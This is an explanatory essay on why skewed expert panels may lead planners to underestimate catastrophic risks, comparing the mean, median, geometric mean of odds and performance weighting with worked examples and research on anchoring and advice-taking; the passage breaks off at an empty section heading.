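# Skewed expert disagreement and the underestimation of catastrophic risks

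## The claim that decision-makers settle on figures that are too low

When a disaster is too rare for its probability to be estimated from past cases, the governments and companies that must plan for it usually ask experts. The experts often disagree, and often in a lopsided way. Suppose eight experts on a panel of ten put the chance of a certain disaster this century at 1%, and the other two put it at 40%. The median, or middle estimate, is 1%, while the mean, or average, is 8.8%. An official who uses the median plans for a risk almost nine times smaller than an official who uses the mean.

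A recurring worry about catastrophic risks is that decision-makers who face such a panel end up nearer to 1% than they should. The worry is mainly about tail risks, which are outcomes that people judge improbable but that would do very great harm. Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), suggested that people who have lived through small hazards tend to treat them as an upper limit on what can happen, so a society that has stopped its minor floods builds on the flood plain. He thought that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because humanity has never experienced it. This explains why people might underestimate such risks, but it is not evidence that they do.

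The ten answers cluster at the low end, with a long tail of higher values that pulls the mean above the median. If the two experts who answered 40% had answered 90% instead, the mean would have risen to 18.8%, but the median would still be 1%. However high those two answers are, the median does not move until half the panel gives high answers. *Median Statistics, H_0, and the Accelerating Universe*, an astronomy paper, illustrates this with a million penguins whose measured weights average about 100 pounds. If a few enormous penguins were never weighed, the true mean could be 200 pounds, while the true median would be about the same as the measured one. This stability is useful to a scientist who suspects that the outlying values are mistakes, but less useful to a planner, for whom those values may be the ones that matter.

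Outlying answers are also fairly common. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports that the spread of human estimates usually lies between the normal curve and the double-exponential curve, which has heavier tails. An answer more than three standard deviations from the centre is about five times as common under a double-exponential curve as under a normal one.

### Uncertainty about a quantity and disagreement about a probability

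Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical judgements from specialists, often with uncertainty ranges. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends it when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Organisers can ask for a quantity or a probability, and a skewed set of answers means something different in each case.

In studies of sea-level rise, experts mostly estimate a quantity. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes an elicitation in which experts estimated how many millimetres Greenland would contribute to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% values separately for accumulation, run-off and discharge. The 95% value is the figure that the expert thinks the true amount has a 5% chance of exceeding. One expert can therefore produce a skewed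 distribution, with a 95% value far above the 50% value, even if the experts don't disagree.

Surveys about AI mostly ask for the probability of an event that will either happen or not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, a skew similar to that in the panel of ten. Each answer is a single number that already includes that researcher's own uncertainty, so the skew comes entirely from differences between researchers.

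The two cases are easy to confuse. The 95th percentile of the ten panel answers is 40%, which describes the spread of the experts' opinions and does not mean that the disaster has a 5% chance of being more than 40% likely. With a quantity such as sea level, a planner can build a sea wall to the 95th percentile and know roughly what chance of flooding remains, provided the experts judged well. If the organisers take only a best guess from each sea-level expert, they lose every expert's upper range, and *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* argues that analysts should combine whole distributions instead. A survey that takes one probability from each person has no such ranges to combine.

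*Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) cites research on foodborne illness that separated experts who are confident but disagree from experts who disagree and also doubt their own figures. Dieckmann and colleagues expect decision-makers to have particular trouble with panels of the second kind.

### Where the high estimates could drop out

The general claim combines three narrower ones, any of which could be true while the others are false. The published summary may understate the panel's view. Readers may discount the minority of high estimates even when the summary shows them. Plans may fall short of what the readers' own estimates would warrant.

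One can test the summary by comparing it with the raw answers. If the panel of ten is reported as "1%", or as a statement that most experts consider the risk low, outsiders don't see the two high answers. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which deals with two industrial chemicals, states that expert opinion is often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessments show. But this statement is about diversity in general, and the writers of a consensus document can leave out an unusually low estimate as easily as an unusually high one.

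Researchers can test readers by showing them all ten answers and asking for their own figure. There is reason to expect readers to discount some of the answers, because people readily find fault with experts who disagree. Dieckmann and colleagues surveyed 342 Americans about 56 forecasting topics, from bird influenza to house sales. Respondents who knew little about a topic tended to attribute disputes to incompetence, while those who thought they knew more attributed them to bias. Only the more educated and cognitively able gave much weight to the complexity and randomness of the subject, and they also suspected bias. But the researchers did not ask which side of a dispute people believe, so readers could suspect the eight experts as well as the two.

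Judging plans requires a different comparison, between what officials believe and what they pay for. An official may accept an estimate of 8.8% and still approve defences suited to a risk of only 1%, because money or political support is lacking. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider policymakers who act on a risk to a billion lives only if its probability exceeds a "noticeability threshold" of, say, 1%. Such policymakers could believe the risk is 0.5% and do nothing, although the expected loss would be five million lives. The threshold is hypothetical, but it shows how a plan can be too small even when officials have not misjudged the probability.

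A better summary does not help a ministry that already believes the high figure but cannot fund a response. Errors can also offset each other. For example, an official who distrusts reassuring reports might be given only the median and plan for 10% anyway.

### Anchoring on a low figure and on one's own belief

Anchoring means starting from one figure and moving too little from it when new information arrives. In a classic experiment from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw it stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

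Later work has repeatedly confirmed the effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds that estimates from people given a high anchor and people given a low one differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. This gap is large, and remains so after a correction for unpublished null results. It shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number, when people have an incentive to be accurate, or when researchers take steps against the bias. A median in an official report is not a random number, so the report's readers may be more susceptible to anchoring than people shown a number from a spun wheel.

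The mechanism is less certain. If people start at the anchor, adjust step by step and stop too early, then hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect of time. Some of the studies did find anchoring. In one, people guessed the lengths of rivers after a hint of half or double the true length, and guesses after the high hints averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer than those after the low hints. Anchors thus pull estimates up as well as down, so readers' estimates may end up too low if a report opens with 1% and too high if it opens with 40%.

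The anchor can also be the figure the reader held before seeing the panel's estimates. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments on advice and found that people moved on average 37% of the way toward advice of no particular quality. If the same holds for the panel of ten, an official who began at 0.1% and read the mean of 8.8% would end at about 3.3%, and one who began at 50% would end at about 35%. Measured against the mean, both moved too little, but the first now underestimates the risk and the second overestimates it.

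Some people start with high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard University put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 50.5% on average, about three times the AI researchers' mean on a similar question. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, and the wording of the two questions differed somewhat. Still, a low published figure would tend to lower all readers' estimates, whereas attachment to a prior belief keeps an estimate too low only among readers who started low.

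### What "too low" is measured against

Judging whether a figure is too low requires a benchmark, and later outcomes provide little evidence about the probability of rare events. Suppose the century passes without the disaster. The eight experts had given that result a 99% chance and the two had given it 60%, so it favours the eight by only 1.65 to 1. Someone who had thought both camps equally likely to be right would now give the eight a 62% chance of being right. Distinguishing 1% from 8.8% is harder still, since the ratio there is 1.09 to 1. If the disaster is human extinction and it does happen, nobody will be left to compare the estimates with the outcome.

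A long series of forecasts would be more informative if people looked at all of it, but public attention turns to forecasts after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is misleading by simulating one forecaster who made the best possible use of the information and another whose forecasts were always far too high. Over 10,000 cases, the good forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the alarmist 6.96. When only the largest 5% of outcomes were counted, the alarmist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The press made much of the economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists. After a disaster, a minority of experts who gave high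 estimates will look wiser than their whole record may justify, and the majority who gave low estimates will look more foolish than theirs may justify.

Even with a complete record, it can be hard to detect a forecast with the wrong tail. Statisticians grade forecasts with scoring rules, formulas that compare a stated probability with what happened, and such a forecast can score almost as well as the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proves that using a whole class of these rules does not solve the problem.

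Simulations can test forecasts of rare events without relying on the small number of real disasters. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed computer-generated worlds 1,000 times from the same moment to closely estimate each event's true probability, then had 24 AI models forecast the same events. In a city simulator, the models' average forecasts for rare events ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. Some overestimation is expected because the researchers chose those questions for their low true probability. In a strategy game, where the models forecast quantities, they erred in the other direction. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile about 56% of the time, when the correct rate was 25%. Human experts may behave differently, but these results suggest that forecasters who set the top of a range too low do not necessarily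 underestimate the probability of a rare event.

Where outcomes are missing, one can compare a decision-maker's figure with a defensible pooled estimate. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' estimates into one, and different rules give different results. An official's figure of 3% is below the mean of the experts' estimates but above their median. The strength of the claim that decision-makers settle on figures that are too low therefore depends on how well the chosen rule can be justified.

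The whole panel can also be wrong together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose an argument gives a disaster a one in a billion chance, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if it were. The total probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. A panel's estimate could be far too low in this way even if its members all agreed and there was no minority with higher estimates to overlook.

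Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is a benchmark for plans more than for beliefs. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies it to RHIC, an American particle collider. Physicists had put an upper bound of about one in 50 million on the chance that RHIC would cause a global catastrophe. With some six billion people alive at the time, that bound corresponded to 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that, although such a chance sounds negligible, the collider would never have received political approval if people had thought it certain to kill 120.

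A high expected loss can justify spending more on a risk, but it is not evidence that anyone got the probability wrong. Some scholars would nevertheless penalise forecasters more heavily for underestimating extinction risk than for overestimating it, because underestimates do more harm. Karger and colleagues object that this would make the forecasts less credible. They would keep the forecasts unbiased and let policymakers allow for the greater harm of an underestimate when they set priorities. An official who wanted a margin of safety would add it to the plan rather than to the panel's figures.

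## How different ways of combining estimates treat a high minority

The pooling rule, which combines a panel's estimates into one figure, determines how much a high minority counts. A high minority is the smaller group of experts whose estimates lie far above the rest, such as the two who answered 40% in the panel of ten. Common rules give that panel combined estimates from 1% to 8.8%, and weighting the experts unequally widens the range further. The rules rest on different assumptions about why the experts disagree, and those assumptions are hard to check for a disaster that has never happened.

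### The formulas applied to the panel of ten

The mean gives every answer the same weight:

mean = (8 × 1% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 8.8%

The panel's median is 1%, because the fifth and sixth of its ten ranked answers are both 1%. A trimmed mean discards the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one 1% answer and one 40% answer gives the panel a trimmed mean of 5.9%.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). An answer of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99, and 40% becomes 2 to 3. The rule multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability:

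pooled odds = ((1/99)⁸ × (2/3)²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0233

pooled probability = 0.0233 / 1.0233 ≈ 2.3%

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, so forecasters also call the method averaging log odds. On the logarithmic scale, 1% is about as far from 0.1% as from 9%, so very low answers lower the average a lot. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two experts who answer 0.1% and 50%. The mean of their answers is 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to only about 3%.

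Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. If the two high experts did well and together receive half the weight, the weighted mean is 20.5%. If they did badly and together receive 2%, the weighted mean is 1.8%.

The rules give similar results when the estimates are moderate. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) uses the hypothetical example of a meteorologist whose models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a hurricane hitting Miami. The mean is 35%, the geometric mean of odds gives 31% and the median is 25%. The mean is 1.4 times the median here, compared with almost nine times in the panel of ten.

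### When the rule decides the action

Suppose a precaution costs 3 units and would prevent a disaster that would cost 100. Its expected benefit is 100 times the probability of the disaster, so it is worth taking if that probability is above 3%.

| Pooling rule | Combined probability | Expected benefit minus cost | Buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.8% | +5.8 | Yes |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 5.9% | +2.9 | Yes |
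| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | −0.7 | No |
| Median | 1.0% | −2.0 | No |
| Performance weighting, high pair given 50% | 20.5% | +17.5 | Yes |
| Performance weighting, high pair given 2% | 1.8% | −1.2 | No |

Small changes can reverse the decision. If the organisers drop two answers from each end instead of one, the six remaining answers are all 1%, and the trimmed mean falls from 5.9% to 1%. If the two high experts had answered 90%, the geometric mean of odds would have risen to 3.8%, enough to justify the precaution.

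If the two experts with high estimates together receive a share w of the total weight, the weighted mean is 1% plus w times 39 percentage points, which passes 3% once w is above about 5%. Equal weighting gives them 20%. An official who uses a weighted mean and declines the precaution must therefore think that the two deserve at most about a quarter of an equal share.

Ordinary tests of forecasting skill can miss differences between rules for combining estimates. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) combines reports of 30% and 80% in three ways. The mean is 55%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 57%, and multiplying the odds gives 63%. Someone who acts on any probability above 50% would act under all three rules, so a test that counts only correct yes-or-no calls would score them the same. Precautions against catastrophes are often worthwhile at much lower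 probabilities, where the choice of rule matters more.

### Experts as rival hypotheses

Tammet and colleagues also derive the conditions under which each rule gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when one of several hypotheses is true, nobody knows which, and each expert's answer is the probability of the disaster under one of them:

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(disaster if A) + P(B) × P(disaster if B)

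The mean has the same form as the formula that Ord and colleagues use for arguments that may be flawed. If the eight experts' theory has an 80% chance of being right and the other two experts' theory has a 20% chance, the total is 8.8%. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean in a similar way, on the grounds that one expert may be well calibrated and have used all the available information, but the reader cannot tell which one.

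This account fits many disputes about catastrophic risk, where experts disagree about whether some dangerous mechanism exists at all. It also makes the precaution easier to judge, because the official only has to decide whether the high pair's theory has more than about a one in twenty chance of being right.

The plain mean, however, uses each theory's share of the panel as the probability that the theory is true, and that share depends on whom the organisers invited. Adding two more experts who answered 40% would raise the mean from 8.8% to 14% without any new evidence about the disaster. The experts may also have already allowed for the rival theory. If the eight gave 1% after considering that the other two might be right, their answers are not probabilities under a single hypothesis, and the formula no longer applies.

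A reader of the essay offered a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent buy. Another reader replied with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them calculate from the length of the sequence and give about one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers one in ten. The tenth person is confused in the first case and the best informed in the second. Organisers cannot tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone, but they have some chance of doing so if they also ask for reasons.

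### The case for averaging log odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds often begin with a consistency property that statisticians call external Bayesianity: updating on evidence that all the experts interpret the same way gives the same result before or after pooling. Suppose all ten experts consider a new piece of evidence twice as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Each expert should then double their odds. The organisers can double the pooled odds, or let the experts update first and pool their new answers. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.5% either way. The mean gives 16.2% if the organisers double the pooled odds and 13.0% if the experts update first.

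The mean has a good defence if the experts represent rival hypotheses. The two high experts thought the disaster more likely, so they also thought the evidence more likely, and observing it should increase their weight. If the organisers reweight each expert by the probability he or she had given to the evidence, the second order also gives 16.2%, so the inconsistency comes from keeping the weights fixed.

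The forecasting record provides a more practical argument. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, an online guide, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it did better than the mean and the median in two large tests. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) reports one of them, which used answers from more than 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics. The other covered 847 resolved questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122. This made more difference than the choice of pooling rule,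 and the guide concludes that weighting generally matters more.

These results may not carry over to catastrophes. If the true frequency of some class of disasters were 8.8%, a forecaster who always said 8.8% would have a better expected Brier score than one who always said 2.3%, but only by about 0.004 per question. It would take roughly 300 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error. Geopolitical tournaments can supply hundreds of questions, but nobody has 300 resolved questions about comparable catastrophes.

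A further argument, from *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, is that random errors tend to push the mean toward 50% because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. The median avoids this, and arguably so does the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 1%. One of three experts gets it right, and the other two misjudge the odds tenfold in opposite directions, answering about 0.1% and 9.2%. The median and the geometric mean of odds both give 1%, but the mean is 3.4%, enough to justify the precaution in the example above. Skewed answers about a rare event can therefore arise even when the high minority has no special insight.

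This kind of error explains the answers of the panel of ten less well. The odds for 40% are 66 times the odds for 1%. If errors of that size were equally common in both directions, we would expect about two experts to have answered near 0.015%, but none did. This is only weak evidence because the panel is so small, and people who believe a risk is tiny may round it up to 1%. Organisers can reduce this rounding by letting experts give answers such as "1 in 10,000".

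The geometric mean of odds is also sensitive to extreme answers, because log odds have no lower limit and a single tiny probability can pull the result arbitrarily close to zero. If one of the eight experts answers one in a billion instead of 1%, the pooled figure falls from 2.3% to about 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 8.8% to 8.7%. If an expert answers exactly zero, the pooled figure is zero whatever the other nine answer. Experts sometimes give such tiny probabilities when they report a model's output as if the model could not be wrong, a mistake that Ord and colleagues warn about.

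*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that probabilities pooled by averaging log odds may not sum to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log odds for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the figure for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. A panel estimating the risk of extinction from each of several causes would face a similar problem.

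The guide notes that the common rules also give inconsistent answers when people convert probabilities to annual ones. If the risk is constant from year to year, 1% per century is about 0.01% per year and 40% per century is about 0.5% per year. Averaging the annual figures and converting back gives 10.4% per century instead of 8.8%. The geometric mean of odds changes less, from 2.3% to 2.2%. The median stays at 1% because the conversion does not change the order of the answers.

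### Shared and independent evidence

All the results so far lie between the lowest and the highest answer. But the correct figure can lie outside that range if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who start at 50%, examine independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one and the combined probability should be 10%. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the correct figure would be 50%.

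For two experts with independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues multiply the two odds and divide by the odds both started from, so that the starting point counts only once. When this method is extended to the panel of ten, the same ten answers can give very different results, depending on where the experts started and who found evidence. Suppose everyone started at 1%, the eight found nothing relevant, and the other two each found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 40%. The combined probability is then about 98%. Suppose instead that everyone started at 40%, the two found nothing relevant, and each of the eight found independent evidence that lowered their estimate to 1%. The combined probability is then about two in a quadrillion.

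Neither case is realistic, since specialists in the same field read much of the same research. Experts who had the same evidence, the same starting point and sound reasoning would give the same answer. A gap between 1% and 40% therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails, though the gap does not show which. Tammet and colleagues show that the geometric mean of odds is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence, but a panel with such a gap may not meet that condition.

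Starting points also affect a common adjustment to the geometric mean of odds. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* argues that forecasters give overly moderate probabilities because each knows only part of the available information. Analysts compensate by multiplying the average log odds by a factor above 1, which they call extremizing. With a factor of 1.5, the panel's figure falls from 2.3% to about 0.4%. This assumes that someone with no information would answer 50%. If the experts had instead started from a common baseline of 0.1%, multiplying the pooled figure's distance from that baseline in log odds by 1.5 would raise the figure to about 10%.

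It is also unclear which experts have made the bolder claim. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who observed the same evolving probability at different times. It began at 50%, so forecasts near 0% or 100% usually came from forecasters who had looked later and knew more, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities. The essay itself gives an opposite example. A coin will be flipped 20 times, and one expert gives every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Only the second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin, even though 10% is closer to 50%. Experts may disagree about what the uninformed answer would be for an unprecedented disaster, and so about whether 1% or 40% needs more evidence.

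### The median and fat-tailed judgement

The median protects a panel against careless and strategic answers. If one of the eight experts who answered 1% had misread the question and entered 99%, the mean would rise from 8.8% to 18.6%, but the median would not change. Someone who wants to alarm or reassure the public also gains nothing by exaggerating. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton argued for the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of voters would consider any other estimate too high or too low.

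Majority agreement is a fair way to choose a figure that most people can accept, but it is a weaker way to estimate a risk. If two more experts in the panel of ten moved from 1% to 40%, the high group would double in size but the median would still be 1%. If another two then moved, the median would rise to 20.5% after the first and 40% after the second.

The online guide recommends leaving out badly calibrated outliers where possible and otherwise using a rule less affected by them, such as the median. This works in a forecasting tournament, where past results show who is badly calibrated. For a catastrophe, often the only sign that an expert is badly calibrated is that the others disagree. One reader of the guide, who had used the median, asked how to combine estimates of extinction risk that came from fitting different curves to the same data and spanned many orders of magnitude. The guide's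 author preferred the mean, though he would have reported both. He thought the spread showed that the possibility of a fat tail dominated the uncertainty and that ruling it out was the priority.

How much weight an outlying answer deserves depends partly on how common such answers are. In *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, published in *Management Science*, Lobo and Yao analyzed more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets from four sources. They fitted a family of curves whose shape parameter is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the double-exponential, and most data sets fell between 0.9 and 1.6. Large disagreements were more common than a normal distribution implies, and the excess was surprisingly consistent across levels of expertise and kinds of question.

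An earlier version of the research used 17 data sets and over 20,000 forecasts from MBA graduates and 50 economists. The graduates answered questions such as how many countries belong to the United Nations and how much oil the world produces each day. Lobo told INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret of success* that errors expected once in 1,000 answers under a normal distribution occurred about ten times as often. Very large errors were about as frequent on familiar subjects as on unfamiliar ones.

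The best way to pool estimates depends on the shape of the curve. For independent errors, the mean is the best estimate of the centre if they follow a normal distribution, and the median is best if they follow a double-exponential distribution. For data between the two, Lobo and Yao propose averaging the mean and the median, which they report performs well across the range of distributions they observed. For the panel of ten, this gives 4.9%, which would justify the precaution.

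The study's finding supports giving a high minority less influence than the mean does, because outlying answers are normal in human judgement and many are errors. It does not support ignoring the minority altogether. The study also dealt with numerical quantities and used symmetric curves, in which large errors are equally likely on both sides, whereas the answers of 1% and 40% are probabilities of a single event and are skewed. The figure of 4.9% is therefore only a rough guide.

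### Point estimates and whole distributions

Roger Cooke is a mathematician who has collected data from expert panels over several decades. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) tested how well pooled best guesses perform, using 40 panels with at least ten experts each. The 698 experts had made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities whose true values later became known. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so a forecast of 30 for something that turned out to be 10 has an error of 2.

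These errors had such a fat tail that their average never settled. As Cooke added forecasts, larger errors kept appearing and pulling the average up. Averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking an expert at random, and panels with more experts tended to have larger errors. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* likewise reports that larger and more diverse panels make pooled point forecasts worse. When experts give probability distributions instead, greater size and diversity improve the panel's statistical accuracy, a measure of how well the stated ranges match what happens.

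Cooke compares methods on 49 expert panels. The average of the experts' best guesses had a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result gave a mean error of 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights.

The effect of panel size is less certain than these differences between methods. Cooke describes the correlations in his 40 panels as not strong, and larger panels may have faced different questions. A few cases can also dominate the averages, such as one pooled forecast that missed a very small true value by eight orders of magnitude. Cooke therefore repeated part of the analysis without true values below 0.1, and the average error still grew with panel size.

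His measure also limits the error of an underestimate to 1 but sets no limit for overestimates. If the true value is 10, a forecast of zero, the lowest possible for a positive quantity, has an error of 1, while a forecast of 10,000 has an error of 999. The enormous averages must therefore come from overestimates. They show how badly a few high guesses can distort a mean, but a planner may suffer more from an error of 1 that leaves a wall too low than from an error of 5 that makes it too high.

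Cooke's results also do not transfer directly to surveys in which experts estimate the probability of one event, such as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so one expert in ten can raise the mean by at most ten percentage points. The relative error can still be very large. If the true chance is 0.01%, an answer of 40% is 4,000 times the true value and would by itself raise the average of ten experts to about 4%.

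When experts estimate a quantity, pooling their whole distributions preserves what a high minority believes about the upper tail. Suppose ten experts estimate the height of the worst flood in the next century. Eight give a median of 1 metre and a 95th percentile of 1.5 metres, and consider 3 metres practically impossible. The other two give a median of 3 metres and a 95th percentile of 5 metres. The average of the ten medians is 1.4 metres, and the average of the ten 95th percentiles is 2.2 metres. Pooling the distributions means averaging the experts' probabilities instead. This gives a 10% chance of a flood above 3 metres, because two of the ten experts put that chance at 50%. The pooled 95th percentile is therefore above 3 metres. Someone who averaged the percentiles would think a 2.2-metre wall was safe, although the pooled distribution gives at least a 10% chance that the water would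 rise above it.

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, compared several ways of combining ranges, using data from two earlier studies. They found that combining ranges can reduce the overconfidence typical of individuals. One of their methods, enveloping, uses the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. In the flood example, it would put the top of the range at 5 metres. The high minority alone would determine the upper limit, so one careless expert could determine the height of the wall.

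Whichever method the organisers use, agreement among eight experts is weaker evidence than it may appear. In Cooke's 40 panels, the mean correlation between experts in where the true values fell within their distributions was 0.39. If errors of equal size were correlated that strongly, averaging eight experts' estimates would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones. Agreement by itself did not predict how well a panel performed. Cooke also checked whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. The experts who matched their colleagues most closely on this measure tended to be the more accurate ones in accurate panels and the less accurate ones in inaccurate panels.

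### Weighting experts by their results

Performance weighting tries to rely on evidence of skill rather than agreement among experts. In the panels that Cooke describes, an average of about 11 experts give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the quantities of interest and for about 14 test quantities from their own field. The organisers know the true values of the test quantities or learn them later. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5% values, 45% between the 5% and 50% values, 45% between the 50% and 95% values, and 5% above the 95% values.

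The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as the real expert did. With 14 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see one or two true values fall outside the 90% ranges. Seven or more would fall outside less than once in 5,000 attempts, so an expert with that result would score close to zero. Because scores can differ by such large factors, the weights can be very unequal, and a high minority may have nearly all of the influence or almost none.

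Cooke reports that experts who do well on some questions tend to do well on others, and that weighting experts by performance works better than weighting them equally, even on questions not used to set the weights. This is better evidence than any theoretical argument for a fixed rule, because the comparison uses real experts and known outcomes. Performance weighting also treats a high minority fairly in principle, since experts' influence depends on their test results, not on their distance from the majority.

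Suitable test questions are hard to find for catastrophic risks. The questions must have known answers, so they concern ordinary quantities or near-term events, and an expert may judge those well but misjudge an unprecedented disaster. Short tests also provide little information about the upper tail. On a 14-question test, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 49% chance that none of the true values will exceed their 95% values. An expert who sets those values too low, so that the truth exceeds them twice as often as it should, still has a 23% chance of the same result. The weights given to the experts whose upper limits matter most to a planner may therefore depend mainly on how well those experts judged the middle of the range. Researchers have disputed the use of such weights for ice-sheet experts.

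## How people and policymakers weigh a high dissenting estimate

Most people who read a panel's answers combine them in their heads. If readers of the panel of ten weighted every answer equally, they would arrive at 8.8%. Psychologists who study advice found in experiments that people gave an outlying opinion less than an equal share of the weight, but economists who study risk information found in surveys that people gave the higher of two risk figures more than an equal share.

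### Experiments in which people discount the outlier

*Combining advice* (Harries, Yaniv and Harvey, 2004) examines how people respond when one opinion is far from the others. In a preliminary study, people saw a small set of opinions once and discounted an extreme one. In the main study, people received feedback that let them learn whether outlying opinions were accurate. Feedback easily strengthened the habit of discounting these opinions but was less effective at breaking it.

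In everyday matters an outlying opinion is often a mistake, so experience would tend to teach people to ignore it. A reader who brings this habit to a panel's estimates of an unprecedented disaster has no past cases that could correct it.

However, discounting outlying estimates is often sensible. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, asked 170 undergraduates for the dates of 24 historical events. They then showed each student the estimates of two, four or eight other students and asked for a second answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice reduced the average error by 27% with two advisers, 28% with four and 33% with eight. With four or eight advisers, the students would have done better by taking the median or a trimmed mean. This fits Lobo and Yao's finding that outlying answers are common in human judgement and often wrong.

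With four or eight advisers, the rule that best matched the students' second answers was to drop the one or two opinions furthest from their own first answer, rather than those furthest from the group, and average the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming. In about 39% of cases, the students kept their first answer.

Egocentric trimming can decrease or increase the weight of a few high estimates, depending on the reader's own estimate. Suppose a reader of the panel of ten drops the two answers furthest from her own and averages the other eight with her own. If she started at 1%, she drops both 40% answers and stays at 1%. If she started at 50%, she drops two of the 1% answers and ends at about 15%. If she had averaged her own estimate with all ten answers, she would have ended at about 8% from a starting estimate of 1%, and at 12.5% from a starting estimate of 50%.

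In a second experiment with 75 people, Yaniv and Milyavsky had a computer generate one piece of advice near each person's first answer and another three times as far away. On average, people gave their own first answer 71% of the weight, although weighting all three opinions equally would have given it 33%. Those who knew more about the subject gave it 83%, and those who knew less gave it 60%. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2005), Yaniv also found that knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. A dissenting expert may therefore have more trouble persuading an official who knows the field than one who is new to it.

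### Surveys in which the higher risk figure counts for more

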